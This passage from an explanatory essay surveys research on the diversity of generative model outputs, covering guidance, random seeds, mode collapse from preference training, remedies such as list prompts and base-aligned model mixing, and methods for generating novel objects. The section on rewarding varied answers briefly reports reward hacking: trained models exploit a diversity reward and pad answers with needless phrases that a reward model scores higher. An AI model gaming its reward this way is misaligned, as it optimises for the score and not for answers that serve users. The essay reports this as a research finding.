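The sampler only approximates this target, even with perfect denoisers. A noisy image could still become several different pictures, and the true target requires averaging p(c|x)^w over them. Guidance instead averages p(c|x) first and then raises the result to the power w. If a noisy image could equally well become the bistro chair or the bench, the correct value at w = 3 is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 0.365, while guidance in effect uses 0.5³ = 0.125. Guidance therefore gives too little weight to images that could still become different pictures. The two calculations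 agree only when w = 1 or when the noise has gone. The finite number of steps and the network's errors add further discrepancies.

The trade-off that Teotia and colleagues measured, described earlier, was much milder than the one in this table. Real prompts rarely divide pictures so neatly, and the study's scores for requested attributes and for variety are on different scales.

A guidance schedule changes *w* during generation and is meant to reduce the trade-off between control and variety. Since a picture's layout seems to settle before its colours and textures, keeping *w* near 1 for the early steps and raising it afterwards should preserve a variety of layouts while tying the details to the prompt. However, if the prompt asks for a chair and the early steps lead towards a bench, the picture may be hard to turn into a chair later.

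### Pushing new samples away from old ones

Temperature and guidance treat every sample separately, so the twentieth chair a model generates can repeat the first. Gwern proposes preventing this with a "novelty net", a small network attached to the generator that learns during use to recognize everything the generator has already made. While the generator is producing a new image, the novelty net estimates the probability that the image has appeared before, and the generator adjusts the image slightly to lower that estimate. The novelty net then trains on the finished image.

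Gwern considered looking up similar past images in a database instead, but expects this would be far too slow to do at every step. A network of two or three layers and a few million parameters only has to memorize, and might run on the same chip with little extra computation. It could also fail by classifying every image as familiar, since all its training examples are images that have appeared before, so he suggests adding altered copies as counterexamples. He reports no tests of the proposal. The generator could make images count as new through trivial changes, such as different paving under the chair. Once it has produced all the sensible designs for a small garden, continued pressure for novelty could also lead it to draw large chairs or broken ones.

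Diverse beam search, an older method for text, builds several texts in parallel and penalizes similar token choices across them. In the experiments in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, neither this method nor a close variant balanced quality and diversity as well as ordinary sampling.

The same paper tests another form of repulsion, which draws a large pool of texts and chooses a varied subset. The method represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers, then picks a subset with probability proportional to the quality of its texts times a measure of how much their meanings differ. For two texts with similarity *s*, that measure is 1 − s². A pair with similarity 0.9 gets 0.19 and a pair with similarity 0.2 gets 0.96, so if all four texts are equally good, the method is about five times as likely to pick the less similar pair.

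On open-ended writing, one version of the method picked sets of ten from pools of 400 and made them more diverse with almost no loss of quality. The gain in diversity is less impressive than it sounds because the score was essentially the quantity that the method maximizes. A better test used ambiguous database questions, such as one about "employees with managers in the NYC office", where either the managers or the employees might work in that office. The method found more of the intended readings than clustering the pool did, at similar precision. But the pools contained at most 42% of the intended readings, and the method recovered only about half of those. Gwern likewise complains that filtering after the fact can't find what the generator never produces.

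On grade-school mathematics, the extra diversity did not improve coverage. The best ordinary sampling produced at least one correct solution among ten for 92.5% of problems, compared with 91.5% for the repulsion method. When the method selected almost entirely for diversity, the share of individual solutions that were correct fell from 68% to 50%. Solutions can differ in meaning by this measure without any of them being the one the user needs.

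### Random seeds as input

Randomness can also enter before the model starts generating text. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a meaningless random string, called a seed, in front of every training example. When generating text, they supplied new seeds and had the model pick the most likely token at every step. Different seeds produced different valid outputs, even though the seeds had been unrelated to the training text and the choice of tokens involved no randomness.

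The experiments used four artificial tasks in which a program can check every answer. In the first, the model learns a network of parents and children from examples and must name two siblings followed by their parent. This resembles a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the word that connects the others comes last, though the writer has to think of it first. In the second, the model must name three mutually connected points in a learned network. In the other two, it must write a scrambled list of links that can be rearranged into a single ring in one task and a single line in the other. The score is the fraction of outputs that are valid, distinct from one another and absent from the training data.

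With the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, temperature sampling without seeds scored close to zero because the model kept producing the same few answers. Seeds gave the highest scores, and longer seeds did better than short ones. The gain came from greater diversity, not from less copying of the training data.

Nagarajan and colleagues don't claim to understand why this works. One of their guesses is that a model without a seed must process every possible plan at once to compute the probabilities for its first word, whereas a model with a seed can select one plan and follow it. Making all the decisions together at the start may help with something like the counterweighted chair, whose parts depend on one another.

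Training the model to predict several tokens at once also raised scores nearly fivefold on the first two tasks. Ordinary training shows the model both siblings before it has to predict the parent, so it never learns to plan the parent first. With 10 parents of 50 children each, a model that plans ahead has to learn roughly 500 parent-child links, while one that learns which sibling follows which has to learn roughly 25,000 pairs.

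Unlike temperature, seeds work only if the model has been specially trained to use them. In the smaller of the two models tested, the advantage of seeds on the first two tasks depended on a truncation setting that restricted ordinary sampling. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on realistic text.

Some ways of varying the input take less work. *Moir* (2026) describes an instruction-trained model that, when given no prompt, began over 52% of its texts with the same formatting marker as a result of post-training. Putting one random token in front reduced the most common opening token's share to 0.66%. This is an undemanding test, since it shows only that the openings became varied. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models that reasoned in a mixture of languages at T = 1 produced about as much diversity as models that reasoned in English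 at T = 2.

Aditi Raghunathan, one of the researchers behind the seed experiments, suggests a visual counterpart in *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026). A random variable would stay fixed while the model generates an image and would determine the image's layout or mechanism before its details. Image diffusion models already start from random noise, which can determine the whole image, but nothing makes that noise correspond to a choice between mechanisms. Two different starting points may produce two four-legged wooden chairs that differ only slightly in position.

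## How preference training narrows outputs, and how variety is restored

The language models most people use start as base models, which learn to imitate text. A base model's probabilities are called the base distribution. Developers fine-tune the base model on example answers to instructions, then train it on human judgements of which answers are better. Researchers usually call the result an aligned model. It is far more helpful than the base model, but someone who asks it ten times to design a garden chair may get much the same design each time. This concentration on a few typical answers is called mode collapse.

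### Tilting the base distribution

Preference training begins with comparisons. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer *x* a score r(x) that predicts their choices. The usual assumption is that

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

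Developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well without moving too far from the base distribution. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of these methods, gives the standard objective. With p(x) for the base distribution and q(x) for the new one, both for a fixed prompt, it is to maximize

Σ q(x) r(x) − β · Σ q(x) log[q(x) / p(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of q from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, but the penalty can still fail when the reward is badly wrong.

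The best q has a simple form. Define

q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log[q\*(x)/p(x)] + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · Σ q(x) log[q(x) / q\*(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum is the KL divergence of q from q\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore q\*, the base distribution tilted towards high rewards.

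In the earlier example, a model names a material for a garden chair: wood 60% of the time, steel 25%, plastic 10% and wicker 5%. If raters give wicker one point more than the other three, which tie, wicker's share rises to 28% with β = 0.5 and to 99.9% with β = 0.1. A weak penalty alone can therefore produce collapse. But if all four materials tie, the original mixture doesn't change, so in principle preference training should preserve variety among equally good answers.

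Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train toward this optimum. PPO uses reinforcement learning with the reward model. DPO substitutes the rearranged equation for r(x) into the comparison formula, where log Z cancels, and trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Neither algorithm is certain to reach the optimum, so the trained model may differ from the one the formula describes.

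### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't treat equally good answers equally. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like familiar, easily processed text and to think it more truthful. Suppose the reward is r(x) = u(x) + α log p(x), where u(x) is the answer's real usefulness and α measures the raters' liking for text that the base model finds probable. Since exp(α log p(x)/β) is just p(x) raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

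q\*(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x)/β)

Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as a low temperature. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the chair materials get the same shares as earlier at T = 0.5, with wood at 83%. A user could in theory reverse the change by sampling whole texts at a temperature of 1 + α/β. But that would also divide the u(x)/β term by the same factor, so poor answers would become more likely along with unusual ones.

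To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

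The evidence that α is positive is fairly convincing, although the more typical of two equally correct answers may really be more helpful because it is clearer or more complete. The size of α is much harder to use, because the estimate is based on log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If "per token" means an average, as it normally does, a slope of 0.57 amounts to only 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability in a 100-token answer. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give 6.7. In the chair example, wood gets 62% with the first exponent and 99.7% with the second. HelpSteer's rating scale may also differ from a reward model's scale. The estimate therefore supports the mechanism but does not show how much of the observed narrowing the mechanism causes.

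### How large the narrowing is

Most tests of text diversity sample several answers to one open-ended prompt and measure how much they differ. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of such prompts, groups answers with equivalent content into clusters, so ten differently worded recommendations of a teak bench count as one. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this count to real users' open-ended prompts, with ten outputs for each. The base version of Llama-3-8B averaged 8.13 clusters and the aligned version 2.58. A separate reward model gave the base version's outputs an average score of 1.28 and the aligned version's 7.62.

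The paper concludes that the base model is 3.15 times more diverse and the aligned model 5.95 times higher in quality. The diversity ratio means that ten answers from the base model include about eight different ones, compared with two or three from the aligned model. The quality ratio means very little, because reward scores have no natural zero. Adding ten to both scores would shrink the ratio to 1.56 without changing how the answers rank. The cluster count also gives the base model credit for answers that differ because they are off topic, and the reward scores probably reflect some of the raters' preference for familiar text.

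Random choices make a cleaner test because researchers know the correct distribution. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four aligned versions of it. They collected 1,500 answers from each model to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The aligned models strongly favoured 7, and by a standard measure their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base models also favoured 7 slightly, so the later training seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the aligned ones most often repeated none, which would happen in only about one in 650 truly random sequences.

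West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that knew their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. A player that chose every spot with equal probability would win about 85% of rounds. Three of the aligned models come from successive stages of one training recipe, Tulu 3, so comparing them shows at which stage the models lose variety.

| Version | Wins, 8B | Wins, 70B |
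|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| After preference training | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| After the full recipe | 22.4% | 33.2% |

At both sizes, slightly more than half of the total loss of variety came from the examples, before any preference training, so the raters' preference for the familiar can't explain that part.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety after post-training to the limited variety of the example answers. In a controlled test, they fine-tuned models on about 200,000 short stories restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and models trained on more topics wrote more varied stories. They also compared public base models with their aligned versions. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after alignment the larger models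 generally wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits the narrow examples more closely. Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow outputs, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can vary either less or more than the target data, depending on the model and the data set, and that fine-tuning can correct either error.

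### Poems in large numbers

West and Potts held four poetry contests, each on a different topic, with five four-line poems from the 70B base model and five from each of two aligned models. Raters compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant. Preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality, as one would expect if preference training did not reward originality. But there were only four contests, and counting only the winners favors a model whose poems vary widely. The base model's typical poem ranked tenth or eleventh out of 15 for preference.

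Padmakumar and colleagues found that an instruction-trained model wrote more original poetry than its base version. This can be true even if training narrows the range of outputs, because they scored one output at a time. A model can write a line that nobody has written before and then write nearly the same line for the next user.

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for this kind of repetition. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had language models write roughly 70,000 different prompts, and collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The phrase "in twilight's hush" opened 16.8% of the poems from the Ministral family. Given the same prompt for a haiku about prison, an OLMo model began "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model began "Cold steel walls confine".

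Similarity here is the share of distinct content words that two poems have in common. The two prison haiku share three words ("cold", "walls" and "confine") out of 19, a similarity of 0.16, which is almost exactly the average for haiku. Couplets averaged 0.08. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all the rhymes in a model's poems, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. That gap is probably overstated because the human collection had only 1,442 poems. A larger collection contains more distinct rhyming pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs.

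Yet every model also rhymed thousands of different words. This fits the tilted distribution, which makes rare answers less likely but never impossible, so rare rhymes should turn up in a large enough sample. But Matthews and Hamilton tested no base models, so we can't tell from their study how much of the repetition came from preference training.

Different models may also resemble one another. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Jiang and colleagues' 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind* found substantial similarity on open-ended prompts, both among one model's answers and between models. The poems partly support this, as the haiku show, but many habits are specific to one model family. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Models from every family would probably mention light, but a user who wants variety could still gain something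 by asking several families.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses, each with a probability, and call this verbalized sampling. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers "tell me a joke about coffee" with a stock joke but answers a request for a distribution of jokes with a varied set. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over American states, the average of ten answers came close to the states' frequencies in a large training corpus. When asked directly for a state, models kept answering California or Texas.

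In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting, and more capable models gained more. Users can increase the variety further by asking only for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as part of its output, and they may not match how often it would produce each answer.

Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *Verbalized Sampling* reports better results with probabilities than with a plain list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little difference on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of the possibilities when the prompt requested all of them and 93.8% when it also requested probabilities. Adding the request for probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. The two papers used different tasks,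 and probabilities may still be useful to someone simulating how often people would choose each material, but a gardener who wants to see some different chairs can probably just ask for a list.

### Combining a base model with an aligned one

Wang and colleagues' method, BACo, runs the base and aligned versions of a model together and uses a rule called a router to choose between them at each word. One router takes the next word from the base model whenever the probability of that model's top choice falls below a threshold, since that suggests several continuations are plausible. Other routers use the aligned model for punctuation or function words, such as "and" and "if", because the two versions often differ in style there and the aligned model's output is tidier.

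Suppose the text so far is "a garden chair made of" and the threshold is 0.7. The base model's most likely next word, "wood", has a probability of 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the base model generates the next word. The aligned model can then take over for the rest of the sentence. Raising the threshold makes outputs more varied because the base model generates more of the words. In tests of instruction following, dialogue and story writing with models of seven and eight billion parameters, the best router improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative that needed no retraining.

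### Protecting variety during training

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the narrowing instead. They treat writing an answer as two choices, what it will be about and how to put it into words:

q(x|c) = Σ_z R(z|c) · Q(x|c,z)

Here *z* is a short list of tags, such as a topic, a place and the characters. The formula has the same structure as the earlier sum over a chair's materials. Fine-tuning should improve the wording (Q) and leave the spread of subjects (R) as the base model learned it.

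One method inserts tags before each passage of the original training text, so that the model learns to write tags and then matching text. The example answers used in fine-tuning also have tags, but the training loss excludes the tags, so the model isn't directly trained towards the examples' narrow range of subjects. When used, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them. On stories, the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 8.30 for variety with this method, compared with 8.56 for the base model and 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore recovered about 85% of the variety score lost in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with about 73% and 56% in the two smaller models.

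Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. The stories are sometimes odd. One fairy tale soon turns to a soaring crime rate and a decline in the medical field. Springer and colleagues stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the tags would stay varied through preference training, in which raters could reward familiar subjects.

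### Rewarding answers that differ

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, which adds variety to the reward. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a different instruction each time, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A reward model scores each answer's quality. An answer that passes a quality threshold also earns a bonus based on how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar of the other five, so six identical answers earn no bonus, however good they are. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, then makes answers more likely if they score above their group's average.

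The threshold depends on the prompt. The trainers score five answers from the original model, take the lowest score, and add a fraction of the gap between the average and highest scores. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer can therefore earn the bonus even if it scores below the original model's average, and the separate quality reward has to discourage such answers.

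In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained Qwen3-8B model named 40 shades, up from about 18. The average distance between its answers to open-ended prompts rose from 0.132 to 0.482. With no role in the prompt, its average score on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but more than 80% of that gain came from two tests on which the original model had done unusually badly.

The results are less consistent elsewhere. On a task that asks for new scientific paper ideas, diversity barely rose and quality fell slightly. When the model reasoned before answering, its diversity on NoveltyBench tripled, but its quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In one published example, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book and named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night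 Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

Models can also exploit a reward for variety. Training with only the diversity reward produced the most varied answers, but accuracy under the roles collapsed. MoDA includes penalties for length, changing language and mentioning the role, and in some cases quality dropped when the trainers removed the language penalty. One model still learned to begin with needless phrases such as "As a model...", because the reward model scored long answers higher.

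### What the remedies cost

A list prompt requires only extra words and works on any model, including closed commercial ones. Quality falls if the list is too long, so Zhang and colleagues split large requests into several calls. BACo needs no training, but the user has to run two models and obtain the base version, which companies often don't release. Some of the words also come from a model without safety training.

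MoDA requires a round of reinforcement learning, which used 10,000 prompts in the published experiments. After that, each varied answer takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. Tagging is the most demanding method because it has to start with the original training. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during fine-tuning, variety stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Tagging also required a large model to write tags for the training text, and the tags replaced some of that text.

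The gains are hard to compare because each study uses its own models and measures. It would be sensible to try the list first and consider retraining only if the list keeps returning the same few ideas. Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, although GPT-6 Astra's folding chairs, described earlier, also varied little.

### The case for some narrowing

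Developers want much of this narrowing. A base model given a request for a garden chair may continue with another customer's request or a shop's returns policy, and training should make such outputs rare. Variety also has no value when someone asks for a date of birth. West and Potts suggest that predictable play in games could be good for safety, because agents would mostly use unpredictable strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

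*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by one of BACo's designers, connects narrowing with reliability more directly. Yang measures roughly how many continuations remain plausible at each point in a text. Alignment reduces that number early in an answer, and Yang links the reduction to outputs that vary less between runs and depend less on sampling settings. In one test, Yang interrupted a reasoning model's answers to exam questions after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new continuations. Performance dropped substantially in both cases.

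In the tilted formula, the factor exp(u(x)/β) removes bad answers and the extra power of p(x) favours common ones. Favouring common answers may also prevent some errors, because raters often can't check whether an answer is right, and an ordinary answer is probably right more often than a strange one. This could help when a model explains how to join a chair's legs to its seat, but not when it chooses between wood and wicker, and the exponent applies in both cases.

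## Generating kinds of object that the data do not contain

A list prompt or a base model can recover the wicker chair because the learned distribution already contains it. The seat that hangs from a garden wall on a counterweight is harder to generate, because the data contain nothing of that kind and the usual training objective provides no way to judge whether it is any good.

Suppose an engineer takes a trained model of garden chairs and moves 1% of its probability to kinds of seat that are not in the data. Every chair in the data then becomes 0.99 times as probable, and the average log-probability that training maximizes falls by about 0.01. This small drop is the same whether the 1% goes to hanging seats or to pictures of static.

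A high likelihood score doesn't rule out copying. Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı (2016) point out in *Out-of-class novelty generation* that even if researchers knew the true distribution and scored outputs by their probability under it, a program that returned random training examples would score as well on average as a perfect sampler. Anyone who wants new kinds of object therefore needs another test of value, and the methods for producing them differ mainly in the test they use.

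### Breaking the rules usefully

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, gives a formal account of outputs that break the rules of their kind and are still worth having. He builds on the work of Margaret Boden, who distinguished exploring a space of possibilities from transforming the space itself. Wiggins separates three sets of rules. *R* defines what counts as an object of the accepted kind, *T* describes how a particular creator gets from one idea to the next, and *E* evaluates the results. Let C be everything that R admits and S everything that the creator can reach by following T. Then

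B = the members of S that lie outside C

V = the members of B that E accepts

Wiggins calls the outputs in B aberrations. He chose the unflattering word deliberately, because the art world often greets changes of style with hostility.

Suppose R admits armchairs, stools, deckchairs and benches, and a designer produces 20 seats, six of which fit none of these categories. If people want all six, Wiggins calls the aberration perfect, and the designer should widen R to include them. If people want none, the aberration is pointless, and the designer should change T to stop producing such seats. If people want two, the aberration is productive, and the designer should expand R just enough to admit those two and change T to avoid the other four.

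His example of a successful change is August Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms form chains, so a ring broke the rules. They could still judge the idea as they had judged earlier ones, by whether it explained the chemical data, because E did not depend on R.

In a generative model, by contrast, R and E easily become the same test. If R admits every image whose probability exceeds some threshold, and E accepts only images above that threshold, V is always empty and every aberration is pointless. Wiggins's framework shows where a test of value belongs but leaves its content open.

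### Symbols from an imaginary culture

Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016), in *Digits that are not*, wanted to generate symbols that could be digits in another culture but are not digits in ours. They used MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, to train an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a code and then rebuilds the image from it. Only a few parts of the code could be active for any one image, which forced the network to learn strokes that many digits share.

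To generate a symbol, they gave the network an image of random pixels and repeatedly fed its output back in until the image stopped changing, so that f(x) = x, where f is the network and x is the image. Pieces of strokes appeared after the first pass, and later passes sharpened them. The ideal denoiser described earlier would end at a training image, but this autoencoder also settles on other images because it builds them from reusable strokes, much as a patch mosaic reuses pieces of photographs.

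The team repeated the process from many random starting images and grouped the results with k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups by similarity. Some groups held symbols that looked alike but matched no digit, and the team presented these as new types. A later survey, *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (Broad, Berns and colleagues, 2021), describes the method as ignoring the groups that correspond to real digits and keeping the rest.

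Stability is the test of value here. Random static fails because the network cannot rebuild it from its stock of strokes. But a stable symbol may still be an ugly tangle, and the paper shows pictures without giving a success rate. The grouping is also weak evidence of new types, since k-means returns groups from any data, even data with no natural clusters. Kazakçı and his co-authors acknowledge that their system does not rank the new symbols it produces.

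### Letters as a stand-in for the unknown

Success is hard to measure when nobody knows what the new kinds of object should look like. Cherti and colleagues solved this by leaving some familiar kinds out of the training data. They trained models on MNIST digits and looked for letters in the output, which a person or a classifier can easily recognize. The held-out letters came from Google's fonts.

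A classifier trained only on letters labeled many other images as letters, including many 6s as b's. The researchers therefore trained another on digits and letters together. One of their scores, the out-of-class count, averages two numbers. The first is the share of samples that this classifier labels as letters with over 95% confidence. The second is diversity, which is 1 if the samples are spread evenly over the alphabet and 0 if they all resemble the same letter. Another score, the out-of-class maximum, replaces the share with the average probability of each sample's most likely letter.

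They trained nearly 1,000 autoencoders and generative adversarial networks with different settings and drew 1,000 samples from each. They then took the 20 best models on each of several scores and judged by eye whether the most letter-like samples were letters, digits or neither.

| Score used to choose 20 models | Letters | Digits | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class maximum | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Out-of-class count | 12 | 0 | 8 |
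| Letter objectness | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated likelihood of real letters | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Estimated likelihood of real digits | 0 | 17 | 3 |

Letter objectness is high when a letters-only classifier confidently assigns samples to a range of letters. Selecting by this score gave clean images, but they were a mix of letters and digits. Selecting by the estimated likelihood of real letters worked less well and mostly favoured models that generated digits, probably because tidy digits are closer to real letters, pixel by pixel, than messy letters are. This is good evidence that likelihood is a poor criterion for finding new kinds of object, even when it is measured on examples of the right kinds.

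Even the best scores led to bad models being chosen in a quarter or more of cases, perhaps partly because of the formula. Its diversity half counts the most likely letter for every sample, however little the sample looks like a letter. If a generator drew only noise and the classifier's guesses covered the alphabet evenly, the out-of-class count would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as for a generator that drew one perfect letter repeatedly.

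Models tuned to reproduce digits well tended to memorize the digit classes, so good training alone did not produce letters. Even in the output of one of the best models, most symbols were neither digits nor letters. The experiment also relied on knowledge of letters, because the researchers used a letter classifier to choose among the 1,000 models. A designer of garden seats couldn't do that for a category that nobody has thought of. This way of choosing models also gives no credit for novelty to a beautiful symbol from no alphabet, although Cherti and colleagues say they value such symbols and use letters only to show that the output isn't noise.

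### Pushing a trained network off its data

Artists have often worked more directly, by interfering with networks that already work. Researchers in computational creativity call this active divergence, which means using generative networks in ways that do not simply reproduce the training data. Many examples in the survey by Broad and colleagues involve generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an image is real. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes and the generator gets better at producing images that pass as real.

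One technique reverses the generator's training objective after normal training. Normally the generator is trained to increase log D, which is −0.1 for an image with D = 0.9 and −4.6 for one with D = 0.01. If an artist freezes the discriminator and trains the generator to decrease log D, its images move toward those the discriminator rates as most fake. Broad and two collaborators did this with a model that made photorealistic faces. The faces grew steadily more uncanny, and eventually the model collapsed to a few outputs. This is unsurprising, because the reversed loss has no term for variety, so the generator can minimize it by producing a single very fake-looking picture. Broad chose a version of the model saved before the collapse and turned some of its images into the art series *Being Foiled*.

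Network bending leaves the weights alone and alters the signals that pass through the network. For a generator with two layers and random input z, the usual calculation is

h = s(W₁z + b₁), image = s(W₂h + b₂)

where the W's and b's are learned numbers and s is a fixed nonlinear function. Bending inserts another function f between the layers:

image = s(W₂ · f(h) + b₂)

In practice f is a standard image filter, and the user can apply it to all of the layer's features, a random selection of them, or a few specific ones. If one feature marks where a chair's legs go, a filter that thickens it might fuse the legs into a skirt. Because the second layer hasn't changed, it might still give the skirt a convincing wood grain.

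The intact layers preserve some of the realism, but neither technique checks whether the result is worth having. An artist looks through the outputs and keeps the good ones, so the artist fills the role of E in Wiggins's terms. Broad and colleagues say that the field needs much better ways to evaluate these methods.

### Paintings that fit no style

The training of Creative Adversarial Networks limits how strange their outputs can be. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) starts from psychological theories about art, which hold that artists must keep changing their style because audiences grow used to it, but that people dislike art that departs too far from what they know. Ordinary GAN training does not encourage any change in style, because a generator that copied existing paintings would fool the discriminator completely.

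The discriminator in CAN has two jobs, which it learns from paintings labelled by style, such as Baroque or Impressionism. It estimates whether an image is real art, and it assigns a probability sₖ to each of K styles. The generator, which never sees a painting, is trained to score well as art and also to minimize

style loss = −Σₖ [(1/K) · log sₖ + (1 − 1/K) · log(1 − sₖ)]

This is lowest when every style is equally likely. With four styles and natural logarithms, it works out as follows.

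| What the discriminator thinks | Style probabilities | Style loss |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.25 |
| One of two styles | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.68 |
| Clearly one style | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 6.11 |

The loss grows without limit as the discriminator's confidence in a single style approaches certainty, so a good imitation of a Baroque painting receives a very high loss. The loss for a cross between two styles is lower, but still higher than for a picture that resembles no style more than another. Static might also produce no clear style classification. The art-or-not-art signal is meant to exclude static, which makes it the main safeguard against nonsense.

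Elgammal and colleagues report that people could not distinguish CAN's images from works by contemporary artists shown at leading art fairs. This is evidence that the images pass as art, but weaker evidence that their style is new, since a skilful imitation could also pass. The method also needs a list of categories to avoid. For garden seats, the list could be armchair, stool, deckchair and bench. The loss would then favour any seat that was hard to classify, which would include a hanging seat but might also include an armchair drawn from an awkward angle.

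### Driving images into improbable regions

In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, Song and Elgammal (2026) search without the list for images that the model is unlikely to generate. They use Kandinsky 2.1, which turns a prompt into an embedding, 768 numbers that represent the image to be generated, and then renders the embedding as a picture. The embeddings come from CLIP, a pair of networks that give similar embeddings to matching images and captions.

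For a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", the method first draws 5,000 embeddings, reduces each to its 50 most informative dimensions, and fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to them. Along these dimensions the log-probability of an embedding is

constant − ½ · (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₅₀²)

where dᵢ is its distance from the average in direction i, measured in standard deviations. Training then adjusts a small part of the model to make this quantity as low as possible.

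The formula has no stopping point. Moving from two to three standard deviations in one direction lowers the log-probability by 2.5, and moving from three to four lowers it by another 3.5, so the pressure to move further increases with distance. Song and Elgammal demonstrated the effect by removing the safeguards and generating images of aliens. People rated the images for creativity on a scale from 0 to 5, with the model's default alien fixed at 1 and images that no longer showed aliens at 0. As training continued, ratings rose to about 4 and then fell to 0.

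Two safeguards are meant to stop the process near the top of that curve. The anchor loss measures the distance between the image's embedding and the prompt's, and when that distance passes a threshold, training switches to reducing it. Every 25 steps, a vision-language model also checks whether a rendered image still shows, for example, a vehicle, and the run ends if the check fails.

The researchers tested whether the anchor and the language model were both necessary by trying to generate pictures of fruit. Without the anchor, the pictures drifted away from fruit altogether. With the anchor but without the language model, the main subject became a human figure decorated with small fruit motifs, which were enough to keep the embedding close to "fruit".

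Optimizing for improbability can also produce uninteresting changes. When the subject was a handbag, the method at first made the image rarer by changing the background in unattractive ways. Gwern's novelty net could fail in the same way. To correct this, Song and Elgammal fitted another Gaussian to the unwanted images and penalized anything near it. The next attempt had an unpleasant style, so they excluded that too. The third produced handbags with new shapes and patterns, though a person's taste had guided much of the search.

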